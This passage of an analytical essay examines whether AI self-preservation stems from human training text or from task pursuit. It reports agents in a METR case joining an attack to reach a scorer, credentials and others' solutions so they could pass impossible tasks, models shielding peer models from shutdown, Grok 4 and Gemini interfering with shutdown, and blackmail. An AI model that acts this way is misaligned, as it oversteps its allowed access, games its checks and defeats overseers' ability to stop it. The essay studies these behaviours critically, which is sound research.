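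Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR had AI systems label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several labels, and none of the labels was survival. Ninety-seven agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 were interested more broadly in credentials or shared infrastructure.

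This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into computers to help it win. The agents knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few agents held back on ethical grounds, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that the group needed but that could crash them or make them fail their tasks. One had a very large budget left but expected the scorer to reject its answer, so it concluded that its own utility was probably near zero and that sacrifice was rational. Another agent, which had the same task as an earlier agent but started with a larger budget, received the earlier agent's notes so that it could take over the research. Yudkowsky's machine would have treated the visitor from Aldebaran much the same way, although here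 the earlier agent kept running.

Some of the agents cared about more than their tasks. METR found that 21 of the 100 wanted to help their peers or the group. Before one risky experiment, an agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget but that fairness told it to go ahead. That language is very human, so imitation could explain some of the self-sacrifice, just as it could explain blackmail, because people write about loyalty as well as survival. Training could also explain it, since one researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

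The evidence also has serious gaps. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and didn't check the motive labels in detail. It didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The agents' reasons for joining an attack don't show how they would have responded to a real choice between their own survival and someone else's success. The case therefore can't rule out that the agents want to survive, even though it shows that they can do serious harm for the sake of a task.

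A University of California study found that AI models protected other models from harm. Fortune (2026) reports that this "peer preservation" increased when the models knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that models may have learned the pattern from people, who protect their families and sometimes strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither motive would be self-interest. But a model that refuses to shut down another model can be as much of a problem for an engineer as one that refuses to shut itself down.

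### How much comes from the training text

Mao makes the strongest claim for inheritance from human data, arguing that self-preservation in current models is most likely a pattern learned from training text full of the human instinct to survive. Mao reasons that current models can't work out instrumental goals for themselves.

That is hard to reconcile with the shutdown tests. Gemini's reasoning referred to its unfinished task, and it stopped resisting once the task was finished. The inference from having a task to avoiding shutdown is also simple enough that Omohundro's nephew could follow it at nine. A model may have learned it from human writing, but it can use the inference without sharing the human fear of death.

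Mao's own experiments don't settle the question. Training a model on 500 artificial examples changed how it wrote about endings, on all five of Mao's measures. But Mao measured language, and says the paper doesn't test whether such a model would stop resisting shutdown.

Removing an inherited wish to survive wouldn't necessarily stop the resistance anyway. Mao defines an AI as indifferent to its own existence when

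*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)

Here *s* and *s*′ are two situations that differ only in whether the AI is running, *U* is the value the AI gives a situation, and *G* is how well the situation achieves the AI's final goal. If staying on would let the AI prove 100 more theorems, each worth one unit, then it values staying on at exactly 100 units, with nothing added for being alive. This describes the plain prover, which still resists a permanent shutdown. Mao proposes an additional constraint to stop an AI from considering its own existence when it plans. But changing the training text to remove the human instinct wouldn't supply that constraint by itself.

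The differences between models also count against inheritance from human text as the main explanation. Language models learn from broadly similar human writing, yet Grok 4 interfered with its shutdown about 90% of the time under instructions that greatly reduced resistance in most other models. Chin infers that specific training choices matter more than anything common to all language models. Human text may still give every model the tendency, with some companies' later training suppressing it better, but even then the text alone wouldn't determine how a model behaves.

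The evidence therefore doesn't support the word "mostly". Models very probably learned from human text how to blackmail and plead for their lives, and some may also have learned a weak preference for their own survival from it. Their behavior in shutdown tests and office tasks fits better with trying to finish something. Reward in training is at least as plausible a source of that behavior as imitation, although researchers haven't yet determined whether it is a learned habit or comes from reasoning about the task.

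Companies will probably keep selecting for that kind of persistence because customers want it. As Chin points out, an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project, but an agent that treats every obstacle as something to overcome may treat a shutdown order the same way. OpenAI itself called the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack highly persistent. Companies can reward agents for stopping when people tell them to, and buyers who have had trouble with a stubborn agent may well insist on it. But companies and buyers can select against resistance only when they notice it, so an agent that resists without being detected could still look like the most productive one.
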